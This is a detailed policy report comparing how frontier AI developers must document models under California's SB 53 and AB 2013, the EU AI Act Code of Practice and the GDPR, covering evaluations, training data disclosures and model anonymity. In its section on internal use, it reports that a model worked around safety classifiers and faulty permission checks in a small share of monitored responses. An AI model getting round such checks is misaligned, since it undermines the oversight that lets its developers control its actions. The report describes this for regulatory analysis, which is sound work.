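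Evaluators must have enough access, time and computing power to do the work. Access may include the model version with the fewest safeguards and the chain of thought, which is the text the model produces while working through a problem. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. A company that gave outside evaluators three days with the finished product could truthfully report their involvement in California, but would have difficulty convincing the AI Office that this access was enough.

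In the virology example, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science would count as external evaluators only if they had conducted the evaluation themselves and met the independence test. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. METR's test of how well the model could automate AI research is closer to an external evaluation under the Code, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

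Some evaluators also publish their own results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once in one set of hacking tests. On a harder benchmark that uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and neither model solved any in the top category. A Model Report must include available reports from the external evaluators involved in the required tests, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, and the developer does not have to endorse them.

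After a model's release, the Code also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and cannot normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

### When a company must report again

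Under the state laws, a developer needs a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and a large frontier developer largely decides in its own framework which changes to a model require a new report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also leaves "material modification" undefined in its rules on safety frameworks.

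To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. According to AGORA's copy of the law, this excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing a report.

The Code has a broader trigger for updates. A company must update its Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable, even if it has not changed the model.

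The table applies these rules to some common events, assuming that the original model is a frontier model in the United States and a systemic-risk model in Europe.

| Event | New transparency report under state law? | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects a fault that makes some answers too long | No | No update |
| It lets the same model reason for ten times longer, which makes the model much better at hacking | Unclear; depends partly on the company's own definition | Update before the change reaches the market |
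| It connects the model to tools that let it control other computers | Unclear, for the same reason | Update before release if this materially changes what the model can do |
| Researchers find a reliable way around the model's safeguards | No | Update within a reasonable time if this undermines the argument for release |
| Another company's similar model causes a serious incident | No | Update if the incident undermines the argument |
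| The company releases a smaller, weaker model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | New Model Report, possibly with lighter duties |
| Six months pass | No | Update for the company's most capable models if their abilities or behaviour have changed, with some exceptions |

The second row shows why an update that looks minor can count under one law and not another. The Code lists an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer as a possible reason for an update. This applies even though the company has not retrained the model and its engineers might reasonably call the increase a change of settings. An argument for release based on the model's old hacking scores would no longer be reliable.

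OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and expanded it twice that month. An appendix added on 22 September covers two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Another, added a week later, covers "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra.

If Sol and Luna are frontier models, each needs a transparency report by its release, which could be an appendix to an existing system card. Dots run on a model that OpenAI had already documented, so they may not require a new transparency report. Under the Code, though, OpenAI would have to consider whether running the model continuously as an agent materially changes its uses or capabilities. If it does, OpenAI would have to update the Model Report before the launch.

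#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code requires less work for a model that adds no significant risk beyond that of a model the company has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains three related models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it applies similar mitigations to Sonnet, it does not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

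For each risk, a company has to show three things about the new model. First, the company does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the older one on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there is no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

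The older model must normally have undergone the Code's full assessment and have a Model Report already at the AI Office. A company can also use a model that was on the market before the Code was published, if the company knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is a weaker basis for comparison because the model may never have been assessed to the Code's standard.

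A model that qualifies by comparison with an older model, used as a safe reference, does not need external evaluators, a public summary of its Model Report or routine six-monthly updates. It still needs a Model Report, which must justify the comparison. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

State law has no such category. It requires the same transparency report for all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of capability, and none for models trained with fewer, even if they turn out to be more dangerous.

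### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. During that time it does not need a transparency report or a Model Report. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

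A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. METR says the obligations in New York and Illinois are otherwise the same as California's, so developers will probably have to send similar summaries there from 2027.

Internal use of a model carries some of the same risks as public release, and some greater ones. Staff may give a model access to valuable code and internal systems before its safeguards are complete. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic concluded that in these cases the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. A company could report findings like these in its summary for California and explain why it considered the risk low.

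GPT-6 Astra is an example of a framework applying before a model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach this level, its framework required safeguards even for internal use. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its work for signs of misbehaviour and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new rules.

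SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. It refers to "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment during a quarter might argue that it had nothing to send. That argument would be weak if the developer had promised regular assessments in its framework.

The public will not see the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be more candid, but outsiders cannot compare what a company told the state with what it later published.

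The Code has no direct equivalent to these quarterly summaries. It requires lighter tests during development. Its Model Report covers the company's own use of the model but is not due until release. Suppose the San Francisco company finishes training in September 2026, lets its engineers use the model from October and releases it in January 2027. A summary could be due in California before the end of 2026, but the AI Office might not receive the Model Report until January.

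### How complete and comparable published evaluations are

All these documents depend on evaluations that others can interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how well developers and independent testers publicly report their results. It combines existing databases covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its account of what a good report should contain is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with a small group of evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

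One study checked whether each test result came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For most tests, the required items were the limit on the length of the model's answers and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Tests of AI agents also needed details such as the evaluation plan.

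Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and a third party had reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them.

The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had information for about three of the 28 fields that the researchers checked (10.7%). Scores were usually present, but known limitations and intended uses were often missing, so readers would struggle to interpret the scores.

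Independent confirmation was rare, with results for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs coming from only one party. Among pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The share was 51.9% in a narrower comparison of 181 groups of results from different organisations. This higher figure comes from a small sample, and the threshold does not account for chance variation between runs.

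Applying these findings to dangerous-capability tests requires some caution. The data came largely from leaderboards, evaluation software and researchers' contributions, so a setting described on page 150 of a system card might not appear in the database. Such gaps could make developers look less open than they are. The study also could not cover confidential Model Reports. The study is good evidence that the public record is hard to use, but weaker evidence about what developers know or tell regulators.

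System cards have some of the same problems. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, and the update reversed the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its conclusions about risk, which is reasonable because the scores are close and all far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But someone comparing figures from different cards could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

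OpenAI similarly warns that scores in its older system cards generally can't be compared directly with newer ones, because its tests and grading methods change. On 22 September 2026, it corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. A developer that copies results into several documents needs a way to find and correct every copy.

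A developer can describe every setting of an evaluation and still leave readers unsure how dangerous the model is if the test itself is poor. For example, Anthropic plans to drop an evaluation that asks models to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that a high score would mean a design worked in a real laboratory.

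The Code addresses these problems more directly than the state laws. It requires reproducible evaluations that reliably indicate how a model behaves outside the test. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer could publish a score without the test settings and still comply. If someone challenged a release under SB 53, the dispute would probably concern whether the company had summarised every assessment made under its framework and whether the summaries were misleading. It would be much harder to argue that relying on a bad test broke the law.

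## Technical documentation and training data inventories

Developers must document how they built a model as well as what it can do, and training data is the most contested part of that documentation. A frontier developer that releases a model in both Europe and California may have to describe the same data in five documents. AI laws require three of them: the AI Act's technical documentation, its public summary of training content, and the disclosure under California's AB 2013. The GDPR requires the other two, the record of processing and the notices that tell people how a company uses their data.

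A company cannot use the same description of its data in all five documents, because they divide the data up differently and some require details that others don't.

### The Model Documentation Form

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical information for regulators and downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Annex XI lists what the AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XII lists what providers must give downstream developers. The lists overlap but differ slightly, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains.

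The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines both lists in one form for signatories to fill in. Providers that have not signed this chapter have the same duties under the Act. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

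The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field with its intended readers. The table groups the fields.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of its files | Yes | Yes | No |
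| General architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence and distribution | Link to the licence; channels and level of access | Same as AI Office | Type of licence; channels open to them |
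| Integration instructions, hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of training data, broad origin, and how the company processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected data; their scope; checks for unsuitable data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
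| Training time | Days | A range | No |
| Computing power used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training; computing power needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Downstream developers receive the documentation fields meant for them without asking, while the AI Office must request its own. A national authority must go through the AI Office. For example, an authority checking a hiring tool may need information about the model inside it, which another company made. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary for the task.

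The form limits how precise some information is, as well as who can see it. For a model with 780 billion parameters, the AI Office would see 7.8 × 10^11, while national authorities and downstream developers would see only the range "500 billion to 1 trillion".

The recommended lengths are 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The five written fields on data total 1,400 words, which is enough to explain a company's methods but not to list its datasets.

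In one of those fields, the company must describe any methods it used to detect unsuitable data, including personal data that would lead to unlawful processing. Downstream developers do not receive this field, so the hospital in Lyon would learn that the company crawled the web and how it cleaned the pages, but not whether it looked for personal data that it should not have used. If the hospital needs this information for its DPIA, it should ask for it in the contract.

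For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires information about evaluations and adversarial testing. The form has no fields for this information, but a signatory of the safety chapter will have most of it in its Model Report.

#### What open-source models are spared

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the documentation listed in Annexes XI and XII, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training data summary, as Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) explain in *Studying AI Act Mentions*.

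To qualify, a provider must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Making the weights free to download is not enough. A provider whose licence bans certain commercial users would probably not qualify either.

The exemption is of little use for developers' largest models, which are normally presumed to have systemic risk. It is more useful for the smaller open models that some developers also release. AB 2013 and the GDPR have no equivalent exemption.

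### What each document must say about training data

The table compares the five documents. A developer would normally write all of them from a data inventory, an internal register of its datasets.

| Document | What it describes | Origin of the data | Personal data | Amount | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | One model's training, testing and validation data | Broad categories, with about 300 words on methods | Methods for detecting data that would lead to unlawful processing | Total number of data points | Authorities on request; downstream developers for some fields |
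| EU training data summary | One model's training data, by type of source | Names of large public datasets; largest 10% of crawled domains | No general question; must state whether the company used its users' data | One of three ranges for each type of content | The public |
| AB 2013 disclosure | Datasets used to develop a system or service | Sources or owners | Whether the datasets include it | A general range is enough | The public |
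| GDPR record of processing | One activity and its purpose | Not required | Categories of people and of data | Not required | Data protection authority on request |
| GDPR notices | How a company uses a person's data | Required if the data came from someone else | Categories, if the data came from someone else | Not required | The people concerned |

#### The EU training data summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must use. The first part identifies the provider and the model, and covers the overall size, languages and latest collection date of the data. The third describes how the provider respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content. The second part, on sources, is the longest, and its level of detail depends on where the data came from:

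- Public datasets: the name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of any one type, such as text or images.
- Data licensed from rights holders: only whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content.
- Other private datasets: names if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
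- Data crawled by the provider or on its behalf: the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website, and a list of domains.
- User data: whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products.
- Synthetic data: the names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about any others.
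- Other sources, such as digitised books or examples written by paid staff: a description in words.

The domain list must contain the top 10% of all domains, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider can publish the list as a downloadable file.

These rules reflect the summary's main purpose, which is to help people with legal rights over the content exercise them. The Commission's explanation puts copyright holders first. A newspaper publisher, for example, can look for its domain in the list and decide whether to complain. The provider can say very little about licensed data because holders who licensed their work don't need the summary to learn that it was used. The exact mix of sources also stays secret.

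The Commission also hopes the summary will help people exercise their data protection rights, but it states that the summary does not replace the information required by the GDPR. The template contains no explicit question about whether the training data include personal data, and lists personal data only as an example of what a provider might mention when describing certain datasets.

#### The AB 2013 disclosure

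AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling described in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Section 3111 of California's Civil Code lists them:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
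- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them, and why
- when the data were collected, and whether collection is continuing
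- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law requires only a yes or no on several topics. It does not require a list of domains or define "high-level", so two developers with similar data could publish very different amounts of detail.

AB 2013 asks whether training datasets contain personal information as defined in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes much information that people have lawfully made public. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a developer could describe the same page as containing no personal information in California and as containing personal data in Europe. For a large web crawl, "yes" is still the safer answer in California, because some pages will contain leaked or private information that nobody lawfully made public.

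#### The GDPR record of processing

Article 30 of the GDPR requires a controller to keep a record of its processing activities. For each activity, the record must contain:

- the controller's name and contact details, and those of any joint controller, EU representative and data protection officer
- the purposes of the processing
- the categories of people and of personal data
- the categories of recipients
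- any transfers outside the EU, and in some cases the safeguards for them
- where possible, the time limits for deleting each category of data
- where possible, a general description of security measures.

Article 30 does not require the company to name its datasets, say where the data came from or state its legal basis. Many companies add these details because they need them elsewhere.

A record of processing is organized by purpose, so a list of datasets does not qualify as one, however detailed it is. An entry for "training general-purpose language models" might cover 200 datasets. A single dataset might fall under three entries if the company uses it to train those models, build a search engine and test a content filter.

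A developer also keeps a shorter record of its work as a processor. For the Lyon hospital's patient records, Article 30(2) of the GDPR requires the developer to list the hospital's details, the kinds of processing it carries out for the hospital, any transfers and its security measures.

#### Notices to individuals

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a company collects personal data from the person concerned, such as someone typing a question into its chatbot. When it collects the data, the company must tell the person who it is, why it is using the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, whether it will transfer the data outside the EU and how long it will keep it. It must also explain the person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority.

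Article 14 applies when personal data come from somewhere other than the person they describe, such as a web page. The company must also tell that person the categories of data and their source, including whether the source was publicly accessible. It must normally provide this information within a month.

A company that has crawled millions of websites usually has no way to contact everyone mentioned on them. Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR exempts it from informing people individually if that would be impossible or require disproportionate effort, but it must then make the information public. Article 13, which covers data collected directly from people, such as the company's own chatbot users, has no such exception.

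### One web crawl in all five documents

Suppose the San Francisco company ran its own crawler from January to June 2026. After filtering, the crawl contained 31 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 20 million domains. Other text brought the total to 43 trillion. One site was the personal blog of a teacher in Porto, who had written about her cancer treatment. The blog was about the five-millionth largest site in the crawl by volume of text.

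In the Model Documentation Form, the company ticks "web crawling" and explains how it chose and filtered the pages. It reports 4.3 × 10^13 tokens to the AI Office and can round this to 4 × 10^13 for national authorities, but the teacher will never see the form. The form requires only totals, so the company need not state how much of the data came from the crawl.

In its EU summary, the company selects "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top range for text. It names its crawler and states whether it obeyed robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. It also publishes a list of two million domains, but the teacher's blog is too small to be on it. A small or medium-sized company could have listed just 1,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted site.

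For blogs hosted on a large platform, the list would show only the platform's name, because it needs to include only the main part of each address. Thousands of bloggers would therefore not know whether the crawler had reached their pages.

Part of the AB 2013 disclosure might read:

"We trained the model partly on text collected from public websites between January and June 2026. The text includes copyrighted material and may include personal information. We removed duplicates and low-quality pages to make the model more accurate."

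The company would also need to cover the remaining topics, such as when it first used the data. The teacher would learn that the company had used public websites, but not which ones.

In the GDPR record, the crawl falls under "training general-purpose language models" and might not be mentioned by name. The record covers people who wrote web pages, people mentioned on them and chatbot users. Their data include names, contact details, opinions and, incidentally, information about health. The company also lists its cloud provider as a recipient and gives the date when it will delete the raw pages.

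The Article 14 notice is the most useful document for the teacher. It must identify the source of the data and explain how she can object. It is also due much earlier than the other documents she can read. The crawl began in January 2026, so a notice first published with the model in January 2027 would be almost a year late.

#### If the company had downloaded the crawl

If the company had taken the same pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, they would count as a public dataset in the EU summary. The company would give the archive's name and a link, but no list of domains. In the form, it would tick "publicly available datasets" instead of "web crawling", and in California it would name Common Crawl as the source.

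The record of processing might not change at all, because the purpose, people and categories of data would be the same.

A weakness in the EU template is that the company has less to publish if someone else did the crawling, even though the teacher's interests are the same in both cases. The company can't avoid the domain list by hiring a contractor, since the template covers crawling on the provider's behalf, but it can by using an existing archive.

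### What the draft web-scraping guidelines ask for

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone to do it, or reuse data that another organisation has scraped.

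A developer that instructs a scraping contractor is generally the controller, and the contractor is its processor. If the developer instead obtains an existing dataset, it and the original scraper are in principle each responsible for their own processing. In the Common Crawl example, the San Francisco company would still need its own record and notice.

#### Data mapping and inventories

The draft lists steps that a controller should take before it collects anything:

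- consider using synthetic data instead of personal data
- define precise criteria for what to collect
- undertake a data mapping and inventory process
- filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or location data
- exclude types of website that tend to contain sensitive data, such as social networks used mainly by children
- exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt.

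During and after collection, the company should filter out personal data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Where feasible, it should replace personal data with synthetic data or make people harder to identify. The EDPB also recommends recording when the company scraped each item and checking random samples for accuracy.

The draft does not specify what an inventory must contain. Its other recommendations suggest that an inventory should list at least the sources, the dates of collection, the likely categories of personal data, the filters and the excluded sites. Such an inventory would go well beyond Article 30, which requires neither sources nor dates.

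It is hard to make an inventory before an untargeted crawl, in which the software follows every link it finds. The EDPB acknowledges that a company may struggle to determine exactly which personal data it has, and about whom. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this acknowledgement but argues that the requirements do not always take the difficulty into account.

That criticism is persuasive if an inventory must list every person in the data, because nobody could produce such a list for 20 million websites. It is less persuasive if an inventory can describe types of website and categories of data, because a company could run a small trial crawl, inspect a sample and adjust its filters. The final guidelines would be more useful if they specified how detailed an inventory must be.

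#### How much to publish about sources

Under the draft, a company that does not inform people individually should publish precise details of its sources and its crawler's characteristics. If a complete list would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, it should list as many sources as it can, describe the types it left out and give reasons. The EDPB considers it good practice to include domain names, full web addresses and collection dates in a searchable form.

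This may require more than the AI Act's 10% rule. The San Francisco company has already counted the text from all 20 million domains to find the largest two million, so it would struggle to argue that publishing the other 18 million names takes too much effort. It might instead argue that the full list is a trade secret, but the draft's exception covers impossibility and excessive effort.

A searchable list of training data sources would let a teacher in Porto check whether her blog is included. A company that reuses someone else's dataset should also tell people how to contact the organisation that scraped it.

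The draft gives two examples of how developers should notify people whose data they scrape. In the first, a developer scrapes up to 20 years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers. Contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, so a public notice is enough. In the second, the developer scrapes two years of discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses. It should inform each member because it can contact them. One company could do both, so it needs to decide separately for each dataset, and its inventory should record whether the data include contact details.

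The scraping guidelines also cover when a company may lawfully use scraped data, a question the company addresses in its legitimate interests assessment. The documents can affect one another. For example, if a company reports in its public EU summary that its crawler ignored robots.txt, a data protection authority could use that as evidence against it.

#### Status of the guidelines

The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Shortly before that, the EDPB issued a four-page summary addressed to developers, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The EDPB and the AI Office are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, according to IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*.

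The draft is not binding and may change. Even so, a company planning a crawl now should keep the dates, sources and filter settings, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### The record for bias testing

Developers sometimes need sensitive data to find out whether a model treats people unfairly. To test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people from a particular ethnic group, for example, a company may need to know the ethnic origin of the people in its test. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data without a specific exception.

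Article 4a of the amended EU AI Act widens an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The exception now also covers other AI systems and models, including general-purpose models, but for these the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

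A company that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can use the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
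- The company's GDPR record of processing explains why it was strictly necessary to use sensitive data, and why other data could not achieve the same result.

The last condition adds something new to the record. Under Article 30 alone, the company would have to state the purpose and the categories of data, but not justify its choice of data. A suitable entry might read:

"We used the ethnic origin of 4,000 volunteers to check whether the model's medical advice was less accurate for some groups. We first tried invented patient profiles, but they did not reproduce the dialect differences that caused the errors. Measuring the problem therefore required real questions from people whose ethnic origin we knew."

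An entry that said only "bias testing" would not be enough. The "measures to detect identifiable biases" field in the Model Documentation Form would not be enough either, because the company describes its methods there but does not have to explain why it needed sensitive data.

The company should write the entry before the test and keep the results of any attempt to use synthetic data instead. By the time an authority asks about the test, the company may have deleted the sensitive data, and the record could be the main evidence that the test was lawful. The ban on access by other parties may make it difficult to hire an outside evaluator.

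Article 4a would not cover the teacher's posts about her cancer treatment, because the company collected them to train a language model. The company needs another legal ground for using them.

### What developers have published

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU training data summaries in January 2026, about five months after the duty to publish them began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

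Some of those companies' older models do not need a summary until August 2027. Newer models needed one on release, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, so companies risked little by waiting. The search does not cover what they have published since.

The researchers did find four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as an AI Act summary, so it may not have intended the document as one.

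The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, not whether the answers were true. A high score also doesn't always mean that the developer disclosed much. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, scored 87% and 95% partly because the template requires so little information about licences. The results show that small organisations can complete the template, which makes it harder for larger ones to argue that it is unworkable.

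#### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs of the AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets. They searched every public repository created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began. Two researchers then classified the matches by hand.

Only 1,394 (0.033%) of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application) mentioned the Act. Forty-one of about a million discussions and 132 of roughly 73 million commits (logged changes to files) also mentioned it.

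Of the cards that mentioned the Act, most (1,129) contained statements about compliance or responsibility. Often the owner claimed in a sentence or two to comply, or told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. Owners rarely explained how they had complied. In nine cards, the owner claimed that the Act did not apply. In one of these, the owner treated a computing threshold from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as if it were in the Act.

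Users started fifteen discussions to report possible violations, but one user started ten of them, and other users flagged some of those ten as spam. Public complaints were therefore a weak check on compliance.

These figures do not measure how many developers break the law. Many repositories contain small or specialised models that the rules on general-purpose models do not cover, and a developer could publish everything required without naming the Act. Some owners may also rely on the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues doubt that all of them qualify, and cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence.

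If a frontier developer downloads someone else's dataset and the card doesn't give the data's origin or licence, the developer will have to investigate these itself or admit in its own documents that it doesn't know them. A study cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described their source data.

### The court challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. The company argued that its datasets, and the way it uses them, are trade secrets that are valuable because they are not public. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

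IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the case rests on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. These protect free speech, which can include a right not to speak, and limit the government's power to take property or act without due process.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

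xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In May it argued that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) summarises that brief. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, supported greater transparency in a brief of its own, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

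CAIDP, which supports the law, reported in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that a ruling was expected in late 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. AB 2013 stays in force unless a court blocks it, so a developer releasing a model in January 2027 should prepare the disclosure.

The trade secret argument is stronger against a demand for details, such as the exact mix of datasets or the methods used to filter them, than against a high-level summary, much of which the developer can write in general terms. xAI must also publish a training data summary, including the largest domains it crawled, for any new general-purpose model it places on the EU market. It would have difficulty claiming that the same facts are secret in California. A victory for xAI would remove the duty to answer California's question about personal information, but it would not affect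 the EU summary or the GDPR notices.

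## Evidence on whether a model contains personal data

A data inventory lists what went into a model, but it does not show whether personal data remain in the finished model. How much of the GDPR applies after training depends on whether they do.

The GDPR covers collecting personal data and training on them, whether or not the finished model contains any. If it does, the GDPR also covers storing the model, running it and giving copies to other companies. The developer then needs a legal basis for these activities, and people could ask it to erase what the model contains about them. A company that deploys another developer's model must make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully.

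If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, as long as nobody enters personal data. Unlawful training should then not make later use of the model unlawful, although an authority could still penalise the training. The GDPR would still protect what people type into the chatbot, and the Lyon hospital's patient records would remain personal data whichever model processed them.

These consequences follow from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish data protection authority asked for the opinion because national authorities had no common position.

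### What a developer must show

The EDPB concluded that training does not always make personal data anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the model has no file or database row about any particular person. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For most other models trained on personal data, authorities must decide case by case whether they are anonymous.

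A developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB has not set a percentage for "insignificant", but the term does not mean zero.

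The means someone could use to extract personal data from a model depend partly on their access to it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can query it without limit and inspect its parameters, whereas the provider of a hosted chatbot can restrict queries and filter answers. A filter lowers the chance that a user will obtain someone's phone number, but does not remove the number from the weights. Authorities may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should also consider unintended disclosure, such as theft of the weights.

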